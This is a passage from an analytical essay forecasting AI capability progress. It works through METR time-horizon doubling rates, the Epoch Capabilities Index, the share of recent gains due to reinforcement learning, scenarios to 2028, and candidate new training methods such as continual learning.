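| Models since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 7.9 times | 1.6 years |
| Models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 22 times | 2.4 years |

The last two rows cover the same period, so the difference comes mainly from the tasks. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

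Some doublings also seem to have been easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In this analysis, tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

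Models crossed this easy stretch just as reasoning models arrived. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 2.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The easy stretch may therefore have exaggerated the first speed-up, but progress beyond it was still almost twice as fast as the long-run trend.

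### What happened to the forecast in 2026

The next table shows where the horizon would be after a year, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. In the "gradual slowdown" row, the number of doublings a month falls steadily from the fast rate to the slow one over the year.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 57 hours |
| Gradual slowdown to 7 months | 32 hours |
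| Doubling every 7 months throughout | 17 hours |

According to Faisal, METR's November update put the best models at about a working week (roughly 40 hours), with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time suggests no slowdown. The 40-hour level falls between what a gradual slowdown and no slowdown would produce, but it is weaker evidence because the starting estimate is uncertain and METR changed the tasks again in November. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the 57 hours in the first row could be anything from 30 to 131.

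These numbers make an immediate return to the old rate look unlikely, but a partial slowdown late in the year would be hard to see. The forecast of a full return by 2027 could still be right. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would give about ten working weeks by November 2027, and doubling every 7 months would give a little over three. This threefold difference is larger than the usual error in a single estimate.

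The forecaster may have been right about RL but wrong about total progress. OpenAI's pretraining improved again in 2026, and AI began to help with research sooner than the forecaster expected. The forecaster had expected research to become twice as fast around early 2028, when models might have horizons of about six months. In October 2026, when the best horizons were about a week, METR estimated a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress, mostly due to AI.

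Time horizons may also overstate progress on ordinary work. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's models can do in the company's own research, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. For that kind of work, a forecaster has less evidence of a fast trend, and so less of a slowdown to allow for.

### The same calculation on the Epoch Capabilities Index

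If the whole increase in a slope is temporary, the share of the current rate that lasts is the old slope divided by the new one. The table uses several estimates of both slopes.

| Comparison | Old slope | New slope | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI before and after April 2024 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 53% |
| ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 43% |
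| Time horizon in the LessWrong forecast | 1.7 doublings a year | 3.4 doublings a year | 50% |
| Time horizon before and after October 2024 | 1 | 1.4 | 71% |

The last row uses the 40% acceleration reported by Epoch AI. "About half" is a fair summary, though the comparison with non-reasoning models probably understates what would remain. Once reasoning models worked, developers put their best efforts into them, so non-reasoning models released since then may have improved more slowly than they would have if RL had never taken off.

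The record ECI score rose by 17 to 21 points between November 2025 and November 2026, depending on the fit. A return to 8 points a year would be 38% to 47% of that rate. But the recent rate also reflects faster pretraining and help from AI, both of which could continue after RL's share stops growing.

The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130. At 8 points a year, the best score would have reached about 149 by November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The table uses the four-part formula to show how much of this 25-point lead came from RL's share, using the low and high values of w and assuming that the share grew from 1% to 50%.

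| Source of the lead | w = 1/3 | w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of RL's share | 4 points | 9 points |
| RL compute growing with total compute | 4 points | 7 points |
| Everything else | 17 points | 9 points |

"Everything else" includes the initial jump when reasoning models arrived, better RL tasks and algorithms, the recovery in pretraining and AI's help with research. On these assumptions, the growth of RL's share explains between a sixth and a third of the lead. If that share started at 0.1%, its growth would explain between a quarter and just over half. Developers had probably used up most of this source of progress by 2026, but progress did not slow, so other sources must have grown to replace it.

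### Three scenarios

The table starts from a current rate of 17 points a year, the lower figure for the past year. The numbers illustrate how the terms combine and have no probabilities attached. Unless a row is marked otherwise, compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms and data improve as they did before 2024, and w is 1/2.

| Scenario | Points a year | Share of the current rate | Record in November 2028 |
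|---|---|---|---|
| RL's share stops growing and nothing replaces it | 10 | 60% | 195 |
| The same, but total compute only doubles each year | 7 | 40% | 188 |
| Better and cheaper RL offsets the slowdown | 17 | 100% | 208 |
| AI help and a further method raise the rate | 22 | 130% | 218 |

**RL slows and nothing replaces it.** The old 8 points a year continue, and RL adds another 2.3 by growing with total compute. The result is higher than in the simple "half" calculation, which assumes RL stops contributing altogether. The second row is lower because money or electricity also limits total compute. It would be lower still if algorithms improved more slowly in smaller runs.

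**Better RL offsets the slowdown.** This row assumes that w rises to 1, so that RL gains as much from a tenfold increase in compute as pretraining does, and that developers make RL four times as efficient each year. Small experiments with a better RL recipe give some support for the doubled slope. If the slope didn't double, RL efficiency would have to improve almost 60-fold a year to keep the rate at 17. In the NanoGPT speedrun, efficiency improved about 6.6-fold a year, and participants had years of outside research to draw on.

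**The rate rises.** In this scenario, AI help makes algorithms and data improve three times as fast as before 2024, which adds 6.9 points a year to the first scenario's rate. A new method adds another 10 points over two years. After that, the rate falls back to 17 points a year.

The contribution from AI help can also fade, since the help must keep growing to sustain the faster pace, as Cotra notes. Suppose that research labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that both had to double each year to sustain the old rate of discovery. Sustaining three times that rate would require the combined input to grow eightfold each year. If experimental compute still doubles each year, research labour would have to grow 32-fold. No company can hire that fast, so almost all of the growth would have to come from better AI systems and more copies of them.

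The scenarios will be hard to tell apart at first. After one year they range from 181 to 196, but the two middle ones are only 7 points apart, which is about the width of the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Do new methods keep the trend steady?

A common argument for extending the current trend is that AI has always relied on methods whose gains level off, and a new method has always arrived in time. On this view, gains from RL may level off too, but another method will replace it and overall progress will continue in a straight line.

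A short list of major arrivals since 2012 might include:

| Year | Arrival |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep networks for image recognition, with AlexNet |
| 2017 | The transformer |
| 2020 | Pretraining at very large scale, with GPT-3 |
| 2022 | RL from human feedback, in ChatGPT |
| 2024 | RL for reasoning, with o1 |

After AlexNet, four methods arrived in 12 years, or one every three years on average. If arrivals are random at that rate, there is a 51% chance that no new method arrives in a given two-year period. This estimate depends on which methods are counted. Counting only AlexNet, the transformer and RL for reasoning raises the chance to 72%, while adding the ResNet design of 2015 to the full list lowers it. The gaps between methods on the list get shorter, but that may be because recent inventions are easier to remember than equally important older ones.

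A few large methods would not produce a smooth trend by themselves. Suppose one arrives every three years on average and each adds to progress for six years. On average two are active at once, but 14% of the time none are. With an average of m active methods, the number typically fluctuates by 1/√m of that average, which is 71% for two methods and 10% for a hundred. A steady line on the ECI is therefore more likely to come from growing compute and many small improvements than from a few large methods arriving at regular intervals.

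The argument has another weakness as a reason to expect the current rate to last. If new methods kept arriving before 2024, the old slope of 8 points a year already includes their contribution, and more arrivals at the same pace would sustain only that slope. To sustain 15 or 17 points a year, new methods would have to bring larger gains or arrive more often than they did then, or AI help would have to make up the difference.

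### Candidates for the next method

Continual learning is the most discussed candidate for a new training method. Today's models usually stop learning when training ends, and can use new experience only by keeping notes or rereading earlier work. A continual learner would update itself from the tasks it does, as an employee gets better at a job over months. Hong found that even the two highest-scoring models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on some office work, and continual learning could help with work of that kind. Much of the gain might not appear in METR's time horizons, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project.

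A lasting method would have to carry what an agent learned on one task to the next without damaging its other skills, and do so for many users at once. Results so far are much more limited. The agents in EdgeBench improved by learning from their own attempts, but only within one task and along a saturating curve.

A model could also reason in its internal numerical states instead of in words. Each step could then carry more information, but people could no longer read the reasoning. Diffusion models, which write many tokens at once and then refine them, are a third option. Google previewed one, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. The main advantage of diffusion models is speed, so they would affect the formula most directly by making RL attempts cheaper. This would add to the slope only while generation keeps getting faster.

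There is better evidence from 2026 for having models work for a very long time on a task, since Tillman observed that some models keep improving with far more compute than they used on any task in training. This extends reasoning models, and users pay for the extra compute with every answer. The best-documented causes of faster progress in 2026 are still OpenAI's improved pretraining and AI's help with research at Anthropic. Neither is a new training method of the kind that o1 introduced, so 2026 gives little reason to think that such a method arrives whenever gains from an old one slow.

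### What easy gains reveal about research

The early gains from RL may contain information about the future even if they were temporary. Davidson makes this point in an analysis of whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of compute. The analysis divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back.
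3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

If each point gained on the ECI leads, through all three stages, to another 0.5 points, the extra gains shrink each round and one initial point becomes two in total. If each point leads to another 0.8, one initial point becomes five. If it leads to 1 or more, the gains never shrink and progress can sustain itself.

RL is relevant to the third stage. Some of the recent speed-up came without a matching increase in research effort, so Davidson concludes that effort yields more progress than forecasters had thought. Those who doubt that AI assistance caused the speed-up should raise their estimate for this stage by more, unless hiring or growth in experimental compute also sped up significantly.

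Davidson raises the estimate for the first stage most, because research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown very quickly while the ECI rose by only about two years of ordinary progress. The estimate for the second stage rises only slightly, because compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the outcome of the feedback loop is still uncertain.

Easy gains justify a modest increase in a forecaster's expectations of future gains. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 thought it equally likely that research produces a method as large as RL every three years or every ten, on average. The chance of at least one such method within two years is 49% in the first case and 18% in the second. If one arrives in that time, the probability of the three-year rate rises from 50% to 73%, but the chance of another within the next two years rises only from 33% to 40%. The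 40% figure assumes that each discovery leaves as many large methods to find as before, and it would be lower if discoveries left fewer.
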